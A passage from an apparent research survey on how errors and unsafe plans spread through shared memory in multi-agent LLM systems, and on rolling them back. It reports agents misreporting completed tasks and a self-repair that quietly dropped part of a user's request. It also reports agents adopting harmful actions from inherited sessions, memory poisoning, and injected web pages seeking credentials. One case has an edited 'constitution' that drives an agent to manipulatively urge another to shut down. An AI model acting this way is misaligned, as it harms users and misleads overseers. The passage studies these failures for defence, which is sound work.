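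An automatic detector scored all the text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for an alarm. Across 200 pairs of discussions with gpt-4o-mini, every summary scored below that threshold. After a hostile start, the summaries averaged 0.085 and the replies that followed them averaged 0.141. After a constructive start, both averaged 0.001. A summary can describe a discussion as heated without repeating any insults, and the next agent may still match the tone. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering.

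The summaries account for only part of the 0.14 difference, because each agent also saw the original text of the message it was answering. When agents saw only the summary, the difference was 0.097 by one way of averaging and 0.012 by another. With a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden effect was about a tenth as large even when agents saw both the summary and the original text. Wang and colleagues also report, as a robustness check, that at least 99% of the summaries would pass a threshold as low as 0.03, which can't be right given the averages they report.

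They also compared places to clean the text:

| What the system cleaned | Remaining difference in replies that followed a "clean" summary |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.140 |
| The summary, by rewriting it | 0.086 |
| The summary, by keeping toxic text out of it | 0.103 |
| Each message before storage, by redacting it | 0.0004 |
| Each message before storage, by rewriting it | 0.0006 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that cleaning must come before summarising. But their comparison doesn't isolate timing, because cleaning each message also removed hostile text that the next agent would otherwise have read directly, while cleaning the summary left that text in place. With Llama, rewriting the memory alone cut the hidden effect from 0.015 to 0.003, which suggests that late cleaning can work, though both figures are imprecise.

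The hostile agent was following an instruction, so this was not self-repair, but the same gap between what a detector looks for and what influences a reader applies to self-repair. A summary of a mistaken repair drops the signs of doubt, much as a summary of hostile text drops the insults. Once "probably euros" has become "euros", a filter that searches for hedged or temporary entries will not flag it.

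### An epidemic model of unsafe behaviour

These two studies follow a single step, from a store or a summary to a reader. Readers may also write, and then their readers may write too. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe this process with a model borrowed from the study of infectious disease. Its unit is a session, meaning one run of an agent with everything in its context. At any time a session is in one of four states:

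| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Susceptible | It has not met the unsafe plan |
| Exposed | It has read the plan but has neither acted on it nor repeated it |
| Infected | It follows the plan and can pass it on |
| Recovered | It has returned to safe behaviour, or somebody has isolated or reset it |

Nothing happens to the model's weights, and recovery gives no lasting immunity.

An outbreak needs a first case. If a session starts an unsafe plan of its own accord once in 10,000 decisions, a system that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one case. What happens next depends on the reproduction number, R₀. In the simplest version of the model,

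R₀ = d × q

where d is the number of other sessions that an infected session reaches before it recovers or somebody stops it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the plan.

Suppose a payment session starts skipping the check on suppliers' bank details to clear a backlog, and recommends this to four other sessions before an operator notices. If each has a 30% chance of following the advice, R₀ is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Because this is above 1, the practice can spread through a large part of the system. If the operator notices in half the time, so that only two sessions get the advice, R₀ is 0.6. The expected number of sessions that skip the check, including the first, is then 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

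Unlike the earlier multiplication, the model lets the number of readers grow. In this model, making agents less likely to start an unsafe plan reduces the number of first cases but doesn't change R₀. Defences that cut connections, teach agents to refuse inherited plans or stop infected sessions sooner do lower R₀.

The model counts sessions as carriers but has no state for the shared memory itself. If the advice to skip the bank check is stored there, an operator can reset every session and the next one to read the entry will pick up the habit again. The relevant duration is therefore the entry's lifetime, which may be far longer than any session.

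### What agents do with an unsafe plan

Wu and colleagues tested two parts of the model separately. One was whether supposedly separate agents can reach each other. They examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found several possible routes, such as shared networks, accounts and working folders. In one common set-up, a program in one container read three newly created markers from a supposedly unrelated container. The researchers supplied the address, so the test doesn't show that an agent would find the route. Still, an operator who counts only the agents with permission to read a store may miss others that can read it.

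The other quantity was q, the chance of adoption. Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios, such as handling a refund or releasing software, in which one available action breaks a stated rule. They tested each model on every scenario in three forms: a legitimate task, a direct request to do the harmful thing, and an unfinished session in which another agent had already prepared the harmful action. The unfinished sessions were written by a model with weakened safeguards, and the only new instruction in them was "Continue".

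| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Unfinished session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The percentages are the share of scenarios in which the model carried out the harmful action. Each scenario ran once, so one scenario accounts for five percentage points. For Qwen, the gap between the last two columns is too small to be meaningful. For deepseek-v4-flash, nine scenarios changed from harmless to harmful and none changed in the opposite direction, which is hard to attribute to chance. On legitimate tasks, no harm occurred in 20 runs, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the figures don't establish that agents rarely start such plans.

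In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues cut the unfinished sessions off after about a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. For deepseek-v4-flash, harm fell from 85% to zero at all three points. For glm-5.3-flash-ioa, it fell from 40% to between 5% and 20%, and all six harmful cases came from sessions that still ended in a complete tool call. A fully prepared action seems to contribute far more to harm than the reasoning that leads up to it. Shared memory usually holds notes and rules, so the rates in the table are probably higher than they would be for an entry that only recommends something.

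Nobody has measured the recovery rate that the model needs. The closest evidence is the number of shortened sessions in which the agent went on to finish the task safely. glm-5.3-flash-ioa did so in 7 of 20 sessions after a quarter of the session, 6 after half and 1 after three quarters, so safe completion became rarer as the agent inherited more of the plan. deepseek-v4-flash never did so in its 60 shortened sessions, of which 22 ran out of time and 38 ended without resolving the task. An agent that does nothing in such a test causes no harm, so the absence of harm doesn't show that it recovered.

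These experiments cover a single handover from one agent to the next. Wu and colleagues did not let a plan spread further, so no one has estimated R₀ for any real system or shown that it can exceed 1.

### Deliberate poisoning and honest mistakes

In research on deliberate poisoning, an attacker plants an entry in an agent's memory so that the agent will retrieve it and act on it during a later task. Some of these attacks are designed to spread from one agent to another. Wu and colleagues cite Agent Smith, an earlier study in which a doctored image in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as the agents interacted.

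A mistaken repair made in good faith is written to memory, retrieved and acted on in the same way as an attacker's entry. But the success rates of attacks are a poor estimate of its danger, because attackers word their entries so that agents will find and obey them, and can try again when they fail. The intake agent is not trying to do this when it writes "assume euros", and most of its mistakes will probably reach fewer tasks than a planted entry would.

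In another way, honest mistakes are harder to stop than poisoning. They come from an authorised agent, in the usual format, and often with a sensible reason. A filter for malicious instructions won't flag "assume euros", and checking who wrote the entry only confirms that it came from the intake agent. Defences against poisoning mostly work by keeping out malicious writers, so catching mistaken repairs requires checking what legitimate agents write.

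### Deciding what becomes shared

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that every lasting memory has such a check, if only by default. A system that saves whatever its agents write has simply chosen to select nothing. Their paper is a viewpoint, not an experiment, and it distinguishes four arrangements:

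| Who decides what lasts | What it does well | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Costs no effort | Plausible falsehoods persist |
| Automatic tests | Selects for performance that can be measured | Entries satisfy the test and miss its purpose |
| Automatic enforcement of principles that people wrote | Applies human judgement at scale | The principles have gaps |
| A person or committee | Can judge qualities with no clear measure | Slow, and limited by what the reviewer understands |

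They don't rank the four. An automatic test can check a rule about date formats, but a person may need to check a rule about when to trust a supplier.

Cuadros and colleagues also argue against sharing everything. An agent that reviews contracts and an agent that searches archives are useful partly because they work differently. If both learn the same lessons, they may start to make the same mistakes and stop catching each other's. Cuadros and colleagues therefore keep each agent's working habits private by default and require evidence and approval only before an entry is shared. Background documents and notes on current projects go into separate layers with lighter rules.

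The evidence comes from the records of one running system with a single operator, 12 recorded events and 8 shared principles. Before the system had any approval process, three false but plausible entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. Nobody counted how many other entries the audit covered, so the error rate is unknown.

The records also contain something close to shared self-repair. With the approval process already in place, an agent made up an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The failure went into the shared record, and the operator approved a new common principle that agents should abstain instead of inventing an answer. In a separate case, a proposed new version of the system's registry failed review because it had defects, and a corrected version later passed. Both cases show that agents and a person can revise common material in an orderly way. Cuadros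 and colleagues did not measure whether agents made things up less often afterwards, and they say their cases can't show that human approval works better than the alternatives.

*SEDM* (2025) describes an automatic approach to the same problem. A candidate entry is added to the shared store only if the system replays a task with and without it and finds that it does no harm. A controller then ranks, merges and retires entries according to how useful they prove. Finally, when an agent retrieves an entry for a new task, the system decides whether to show it to the agent. This last step addresses a weakness of any check made before an entry is stored, which is that it can't cover every later use. For example, replaying supplier invoices can't show how "assume euros" will affect travel expenses, even if it does no harm to the invoices.

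### When agreement isn't evidence

A natural rule for shared memory is to accept whatever several agents report independently, but agents that report the same thing may have copied it from one another. For example, the intake, payment and reporting agents may all note that suppliers bill in euros when the intake agent guessed this and the other two copied its note.

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, built a gate called GovMem to address this problem. It groups similar observations and checks whether they share a source, a prompt, a tool or an earlier event. If they do, it doesn't count them as separate support. It then looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies. Finally, it promotes the entry to shared memory, rejects it, or sends it to a person.

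On artificial data, 59.7% of the entries that a simple count of repetitions promoted were wrong, compared with 4.0% for GovMem. This mostly confirms that the method works when the data contain the signals it looks for. A harder test used 120 candidate memories from the researchers' own project, which people had labelled:

| Method | Wrong entries among those promoted | Good entries promoted | Candidates sent to a person |
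|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 to judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Send everything that isn't independent to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |

GovMem was safer than the first three methods, largely because it passed most of the work to people. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the simple rule in the last row was about as safe, promoted nearly twice as many good entries and needed less review. On the 35 candidates held out for testing, GovMem's error rate was 11.1%, with an interval from 0 to 37.5%, so the 3.2% may be optimistic.

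The most striking result, from outside the project, is that human reviewers judged none of 133 candidate memories safe for automatic promotion. Qi and colleagues extracted 361 candidates from public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and picked 133 for review: 11 that had passed an automatic check for verification, 72 that an earlier version of the policy had promoted but that already looked doubtful, and 50 borderline cases. The reviewers rejected 114 and marked 19 as needing further review.

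The rejected candidates included all 11 that had passed the automatic check. Text that had looked like verification was often the standard output of a testing tool, a warning message or a list of files. Other candidates presented what an agent had tried on one bug as a general lesson, or described a failed edit as successful. One would expect these mistakes from agents that record their own repairs, so this experiment is the closest of the group to self-repair, although it ends before any other agent reads the entries.

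More than half of the 133 candidates were sampled because they already looked suspicious, and the standard was strict. Reviewers could promote a candidate only if its support was independent or verified, its scope was clear and it would not mislead a later agent. The result of zero out of 133 is therefore not an estimate of how many memories are unsafe in general. The two reviewers agreed on only 78 of the 133 labels, which is not much better than chance (a kappa of 0.208, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a candidate or send it for further review, and they never both wanted to promote the same candidate.

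The result is compatible with the gains that Kim and colleagues found when agents shared their work without human review, because the two studies put different kinds of entries into shared memory. A piece of a successful run only has to help on average, and an agent that reads it can see what was done in a particular situation. A general claim stored as fact has to be true wherever agents apply it. Sharing records of what worked may therefore be much safer than sharing the rules that agents draw from them, though nobody has compared the two directly.

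It is also unknown how much damage the rejected entries would have done. Qi and colleagues prepared 35 tasks to test whether false memories change later agents' judgements, but have not yet run the tasks.

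## Experiments on undoing a change

Restoring a saved copy is usually enough to undo a change to task state or to one agent's configuration, but not to undo a change to a shared memory entry that other agents have already read, summarised and acted on.

Suppose an operator deletes "assume euros" from shared memory after ten days. The following remain:

- records that agents filled in with "EUR"
- payments in the wrong currency that have left the bank
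- the reporting agent's note that "all suppliers bill in euros", and its copy in the search index
- skills that agents wrote while following the rule, such as a refund procedure without a currency check
- the context of any session that read the rule and is still running

A rule is easy to remove only when it is held in an agent's context. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes this context, which a system can always roll back by cutting off the later part, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. But when there are several agents, someone must first find which agent's context contains the rule.

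### Undoing one change to a harness

Restoring an old version of a configuration also removes every good change made since. To undo one change and keep the others, the system needs a procedure specific to that change. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write such procedures for changes to their own harness.

Each change comes with two short programs. The first runs before the change and saves what the undo will need, and the second carries out the undo. If a change raises a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, the new state contains only the 60, so the first program must save the 30. If no timeout was set before the change, the undo must delete the setting.

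A procedure that works in one state may fail in another, so a verifier runs the change and its undo from 50 starting states. The model gets detailed feedback on 10 of them. The other 40 form two groups of 20, one of which differs structurally from the states used for feedback. The undo must succeed from at least 19 of the 20 states in each group.

Across 600 tasks, the model produced 478 changes that improved the harness. It wrote a working undo for 281 of them, but the other 197 (41%) failed the recovery test. Sah and colleagues then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each failed undo without altering the change itself. Conventional repair with verifier feedback fixed none of the 197, and starting afresh without feedback fixed six. With an extended recovery language, the model fixed 180.

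| | Original language | Added by the extended language |
|---|---|---|
| What it can save and restore | Settings, prompts, tools, routing | Middleware chains, event listeners, files, network sockets |
| How it combines steps | No ordered combination across different parts | Several steps in a fixed order, usually undoing the latest change first |

Middleware is a chain of components that each request passes through, and an event listener is code that runs when a particular event occurs. If a change adds a component at the front of the chain and registers a listener, undoing it means removing the listener and then restoring the chain in its old order. The original language had no instructions for either step.

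The result of zero is therefore less surprising. Even a solver that Sah and colleagues wrote with privileged access to the saved states could undo only 48 of the 197 changes in the original language, compared with 191 in the extended language. The model undid 142 of the 143 changes that the solver could undo only in the extended language. In the original language, vague feedback kept the model from undoing the other 48. Telling it exactly which values it had failed to restore raised its successes from 0 to 38.

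In an earlier test on a controlled benchmark, the model repaired 114 of 120 failures. Sah and colleagues had created those failures by inserting known kinds of defect into the undo procedures, so every case had a solution in the available language and the feedback had categories for the defects. Of the 197 natural failures, 180 fell outside those categories. (These overlap with the 180 that the extended language saved, but the two sets are not the same.) The controlled benchmark tested whether a model can find a solution known to exist, which is much easier than undoing whatever an agent has changed.

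Despite the 180 successes, generated undo procedures may not be the best method. On 300 new tasks with stricter testing, the success rate was between 35% and 50%, depending on how many states the model had to pass before the final test. Sah and colleagues also compared their method, EvoUndo, with a snapshot, which saves a copy of the affected parts and writes it back. When other changes had touched different parts of the harness, snapshots succeeded in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When other changes had touched the same parts, snapshots succeeded in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where a snapshot failed, so a snapshot is the better choice when a developer can copy the old configuration. Neither result covers state outside the harness, such as an account with another company.

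### Withdrawing everything derived from an entry

Restoring a snapshot of shared memory would also erase everything other agents had written since. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a more selective method, which requires a record of the sources of every derived entry:

1. Follow the recorded links from the bad entry to everything that agents derived from it, directly or through other entries.
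2. Withdraw all of these entries, so that no agent can read them during the repair.
3. Work out which entries the system could rebuild from sources that are still valid.
4. Choose which of them to rebuild, and test the new versions.
5. Republish the versions that pass, provided that any withdrawn entries they depend on have also been repaired.

Withdrawing affected entries before repairing them makes useful entries unavailable for a while. Skipping that step cut the repair time by about half, but agents could read every affected entry until the repair was finished.

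The fourth step is a selection problem. Each entry has a value w and a repair cost c, and the system picks the set with the largest total of

w − λ × c

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. It cannot pick an entry without also picking the withdrawn entries that the entry needs. Suppose the operator replaces "assume euros" with "use the currency in the supplier database", and agents had derived five entries from the old rule. With λ = 0.3, the value in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, and invented values and costs:

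| Entry | Needs | Value | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Summary of suppliers | Corrected rule | 2 | 10 | −1.0 |
| B. Cash forecast procedure | A | 6 | 5 | +4.5 |
| C. Refund skill | Corrected rule | 5 | 4 | +3.8 |
| D. Note on travel expenses | Corrected rule | 1 | 6 | −0.8 |
| E. Travel report template | D | 2 | 5 | +0.5 |

The supplier summary isn't worth repairing on its own, but the forecast depends on it, and together they score 3.5. The travel template has a positive score, but it depends on the travel note, and together they score −0.3. It is therefore best to rebuild A, B and C and leave D and E withdrawn. This scores 7.3 at a cost of 19, while rebuilding all five scores 7.0 at a cost of 30. Checking every combination becomes impractical in a large store, since even twenty entries have over a million combinations. Zhao and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent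 to splitting a network in two by removing the links with the lowest total weight, which standard algorithms solve exactly.

They tested the method on records of tool use (ToolBench) and of long tasks with memory (MemoryArena). The bad entry was deleted, corrected, or made obsolete by a change to a tool's interface:

| Benchmark and event | Rebuilt by MemoRepair | Rebuilt by trying everything | Cost, relative to trying everything |
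|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, interface change | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, interface change | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

The percentages are shares of the derived entries for which the system could at least propose a repair. MemoRepair restored over 90% as many entries as exhaustive repair, using about two-thirds of the resources. But even exhaustive repair restored fewer than half of these entries, and almost none after a deletion in MemoryArena. Correcting a bad entry preserves more than deleting it, because the system can rebuild from the correction.

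Six existing memory systems left between 70% and 94% of the affected entries readable, while MemoRepair left none. This result follows from the design, since withdrawing everything and rebuilding nothing would also leave none readable. Zhao and colleagues also report better task scores, but they calculated these from the shares of missing and outdated entries instead of running the agents again. Their formula penalises an outdated entry more than a missing one, so it was bound to favour withdrawal.

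The guarantee also depends on complete records of which entries were derived from which. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of these links at random, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed readable, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link hides every entry further down the chain. If each entry had a single line of descent, these figures would imply chains of about 19 links, so undoing a change should miss fewer entries in a store with shorter chains. Still, an agent that reads "assume euros" and later writes a note from memory may record no link.

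Withdrawing text doesn't change a model already trained on it. In a separate test, a fine-tuned model suppressed 8.7% of what it was supposed to forget before any repair. Withdrawing the stored entries raised this to only 12.5%, and adding a method that alters the weights raised it to 86.4%. When only the weights were changed, agents could still read the old entries.

### Correcting a record before an agent acts

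An operator can start a repair like this only after noticing that an entry is bad. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for bad entries just before one would influence an action. In its main example, a coding agent's memory wrongly records that a project branch is unprotected, and the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history.

StateWise pauses the agent before it acts and removes or changes one remembered record at a time to see whether the agent's plan would change. If it would, StateWise checks that record. It verifies facts with read-only lookups and asks the developer about intent. It then corrects the record, keeps the old version with the evidence against it, and has the agent plan again. A separate check decides whether the new plan may run. In the example, the agent opens a request for review instead of overwriting the branch.

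At the invoice company, the payment agent might be about to send 4,800 euros. Without the rule "assume euros", the agent would ask for the currency, so StateWise would check the supplier database, find that this supplier bills in francs, and limit the rule accordingly.

Peng and colleagues used 150 coding cases, of which 125 called for an action and 25 for a safe stop. The main results come from GPT-5.6-sol:

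| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory | 80.7% | 0% |
| One record corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| One record corrupted, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

The first two rows differ in only one record, so they are good evidence that one wrong entry can do great damage when the task depends on it. The third row is harder to interpret, because the agent did better with StateWise and a corrupted record than with correct memory. Correcting the record can't explain all of that gain, so the second round of planning, the questions to the developer or the final check must have fixed other mistakes. Zero unsafe actions in 150 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

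StateWise also needs a description of which parts of each action may depend on memory, and a way to check them. A branch's protection setting is easy to look up, but the currency of an invoice from a new supplier may not be recorded anywhere. In that case StateWise stops, which is safe but leaves the invoice unpaid.

StateWise deliberately corrects only the records behind the current action. The note that "all suppliers bill in euros" would stay in shared memory until it influenced another action, and earlier payments would stay as they were. StateWise and MemoRepair therefore complement each other, because StateWise can find a bad entry that nobody has reported and MemoRepair can then trace what came from it.

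### Whether bad skills do permanent damage

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the damage from defective skills is "structurally irreversible". Their agent worked through 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 in five rounds. After each round, it wrote new skills with all its earlier ones in view, and it kept every skill.

| Round | Skills | Tasks solved |
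|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

Shang and colleagues then tried to recover the 12.3 points lost after round 3. Removing eight skills they had identified as harmful recovered 1.7 points. Removing those eight and everything derived from them recovered 6.7 points, but a real system would not have the information needed to trace what was derived from them. They conclude that no later clean-up can recover the remaining 5.6 points.

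The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it omits the most obvious repair, restoring the 105 skills from round 3. The model's weights never changed and the skills are text, so the restored agent should again solve about 62% of the tasks, apart from random variation. It would lose the 74 skills added since, including any good ones. The experiment could still show that the damage is hard to remove selectively.

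The missing 5.6 points could also have other explanations. Some harmful skills may not have been among the eight or their descendants. A collection of this size may also distract the model even if every skill is sound. Removing descendants might then help only because it makes the collection smaller. Removing the same number of randomly chosen skills would have tested this.

The theory has a related gap. Shang and colleagues define a skill's descendants as every skill the agent wrote with that skill in view. Since the agent always had its whole collection in view, a flawed skill from round 1 counts as an ancestor of every skill from later rounds, even those that didn't inherit its mistake.

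The numbers are also imprecise. Each task ran three times, and the reported 95% intervals for the rounds are about 30 points wide. Round 3 was chosen because it was the best of five, so some of the later drop probably comes from luck in that round. Shang and colleagues argue that the rise and fall matters more than any single round, but that pattern comes from one sequence of five rounds, and a gain of 1.7 points is only two or three runs out of 150.

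The weaker claim, that what was derived from a source continues to have effects after the source is removed, has better support. In one case, two skills, for merging and rebasing, had been derived from a skill for resolving Git conflicts. Both remained after the original was removed, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks. Chen and colleagues report a similar result from SkillJack, a study of deliberate attacks, in which 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still worked after the records behind it were deleted. Pu and colleagues call for studies that compare removing the source, restoring a checkpoint and cleaning up everything derived from the source. That comparison would answer most of the questions Shang and colleagues leave open.

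### Measuring how much an undo has removed

Ding and colleagues found rollback mechanisms in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and hardly any measurement of how well recovery worked.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure called rollback completeness. They describe it in words, which amount to

rollback completeness = derived entries repaired / discovered derived entries that need repair

Completeness is the share of discovered faulty entries that are repaired, so a system could improve its score by searching less. Suppose agents derived ten faulty entries from "assume euros". If an operator finds four and repairs all four, completeness is 100%, although six faulty entries remain. If a more thorough operator finds nine and repairs seven, completeness is 78%, although only three remain.

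Because the search limits what the measure can establish, Chen and colleagues want every report to state which entries were repaired and tested, which stores could not be inspected, and what remains uncertain. In an experiment, researchers can avoid the problem by planting derived entries themselves and dividing by the true total. Zhao and colleagues' test with missing links works this way, since they knew about the entries their system could no longer find.

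Another approach is to test behaviour instead of counting entries. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) measures recurrence by starting a fresh agent, loading only the repaired memory and repeating the original request. If the agent repeats the mistake, the repair was incomplete. This test can reveal a faulty entry that has no recorded link to the source, but only if the repeated request retrieves that entry. For example, repeating the French invoice request would not test entries about travel expenses.

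### Compensating for effects outside the system

Changing an agent's memory cannot reverse a payment. The usual remedy is a compensating action, a new action that makes up for an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a method from database research that divides a long transaction into small steps and gives each step an operation that can undo its effects. If the third step fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the first two.

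Compensating for an action often doesn't fully undo it. If the company paid 4,800 euros on an invoice for 4,800 francs, it can ask the supplier to return the difference, but the refund may take weeks and the bank may keep its fees. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for non-compensable actions, such as sending an email.

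A fixed label for each tool can be wrong, though. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that withdraws an entry and also follows the entry's links to the actions agents took because of it. The system marks reversible actions for compensation and logs the others as leaked. Its labels don't change with time, so it can't represent a refund that the company can cancel only until the bank settles it.

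The system must also determine whether the original action happened. If the payment agent loses the confirmation of a transfer and asks for the money back, it may be claiming a refund for a payment that the bank never made. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a log on the agent's side can't replace a missing record on the receiving side. The agent should therefore check the bank's records before it requests a refund. Agents also need to coordinate, because if the intake and payment agents both discover the wrong currency, each may request a refund.

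*RAC* warns against letting a language model fill in the details of a compensating call, because the model may invent inputs such as a payment reference. Benchmarks whose tasks only read data provide little evidence of how often this happens, and *RAC* reports this limitation in one benchmark initially considered for the paper.

Delaying an agent's external actions is safer because they are easy to undo before they take effect. *Cordon* (2026) holds these actions back until the agent's whole plan has passed validation, and discards them if the plan fails. Once it has released an action, it can only compensate for the effects. If the invoice company sent its payments at five o'clock each day, an operator who deleted "assume euros" at noon on the tenth day could still cancel that day's wrong payments, but the company would have to ask suppliers to correct the wrong payments from the previous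 nine days.

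## Reports from systems in use

In the experiments above, researchers chose the failures, and many researchers reset the system between tests. Agents in everyday use keep their changes, work alongside each other for weeks and encounter failures that nobody planned. Detailed reports on such agents are scarce. Of the four systems below, only the last does commercial work. The others are a recorded demonstration, a 48-hour experiment on a public network and a two-week laboratory deployment.

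### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for agents that run for months in homes, laboratories and factories. A user asks for something in plain language, such as turning on a lamp when a camera detects a person, and a language model writes a Python program for each agent the job needs. If a program crashes, the system restarts it with its saved data. If errors keep occurring, the system sends the code and the error message to the model, which rewrites the code while the agent stays in place. The system saves the new version so that the repair survives a reboot.

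Kasnesis and colleagues write that a repair gets an agent running again but does not restore what the user intended. In the demonstration, the user asked for an agent that counts people and divides the count by zero once it reaches ten. The division caused three errors in four seconds. The model then removed the division, and the count continued without a reset. The repair kept the agent running by dropping part of the request.

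At the invoice company, the same thing could happen less visibly. If the intake agent's program crashes whenever the currency field is empty, the simplest repair is to fill in "EUR" each time. The crashes stop and the payment agent receives complete records, but some have the wrong currency. Wactorz flags an agent that relies on a field missing from incoming messages, but that check would not detect a wrong currency.

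The evidence for these repairs is one run of one scenario, with no success rates. Wactorz also applies stricter checks to trained models, such as one that detects faults in sensor readings, than to repaired code. A new version of a model first runs beside the old one on the same inputs, without affecting anything. It can replace the old one only if it does better by a set margin, over a minimum number of days and labelled inputs. Kasnesis and colleagues describe no such trial for repaired code and report no results from the model trials.

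### Agents that rewrite their instructions

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for personal agents. It keeps an agent's core instructions in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, to see what the agents would change about themselves. This was self-modification but not self-repair, because the agents were responding to posts rather than failures.

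The agents stored what they had picked up in six forms: their current context, new text files, logs, Python code, skills and SOUL.md. An operator who restored only SOUL.md would leave the other five unchanged.

Liu and colleagues measured the amount of change only for SOUL.md, by counting lines. An agent using MiniMax-M2.1 was especially active in changing the file, while weaker models read the posts without altering it. Agents whose starting instructions put security first mostly left the file alone. A line count is a poor measure of the effect on behaviour, though.

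They then tested whether the changes made agents easier to attack, using 30 web pages with hidden or deceptive instructions, such as to hand over passwords or access keys. Twelve were made to look like pages from the agents' own platform, and 18 like outside sites such as banks and email services.

| Model | Successful attacks with the initial file | With the modified file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
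| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

All four models used the same modified file, which the MiniMax-M2.1 agent had written. For the other three, the test therefore measures the effect of adopting another agent's instructions, not the effect of their own changes. The differences are also small enough that chance could explain them.

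Liu and colleagues conclude that self-modification on Moltbook preserved safety. They attribute this to the posts, since 34 of the 100 most popular ones were about safety awareness and 12 were about attacks. Agents on a network full of sales advice might have learned something different. The test also measured only resistance to deceptive pages, not refusal of harmful requests, which became less likely in the coding agent SE-Agent, described earlier. It covered only changes to SOUL.md, because changes in the other five forms were hard to reproduce.

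### Changes that passed between agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and gave them email, chat, lasting memory and control of their own machines. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. In a few cases, something one agent had learned or stored affected another.

In the most worrying case, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for a chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document stayed on a website where the researcher could edit it. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules, including an instruction for Ash to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution, Ash sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux. Ash also gave the link to a third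 agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

The link in Ash's memory could stay the same while the linked rules changed, so a version history of that memory would not have revealed the new rules. An admission gate would have had the same problem, because the researcher could replace the text after the gate approved it. Storing a copy of the approved text would avoid this. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis followed the constitution, so the case shows that unsafe rules can reach a second agent, but not that the agent will adopt them.

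Another case comes closer to a shared repair. An agent, Doug, had learned with human help to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its downloads. Mira reported what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested a different address, which worked. If Doug had simply written its first instructions into shared memory, Mira would have received a method that worked only on Doug's machine.

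A researcher also asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and only Mira agreed. When they compared notes in a shared channel, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira replied that it would refuse such requests from then on. Shapira and colleagues don't report whether it did, and agents elsewhere in the study claimed to have completed tasks that they had not.

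In a fourth case, a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other. They did so for at least nine days and made lasting changes in that time. They wrote a skill for coordinating their work, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

Blocking all exchange between the agents would have stopped Ash from passing on the constitution, but it would also have stopped Doug's warning.

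### Autonomy granted in steps

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair a large commercial cloud network. Malik works for Microsoft Azure's networking group. One agent classifies each incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The system saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores it if the check fails. It grants the agents authority in five levels:

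| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0. Advisory | Suggest a repair that a person carries out |
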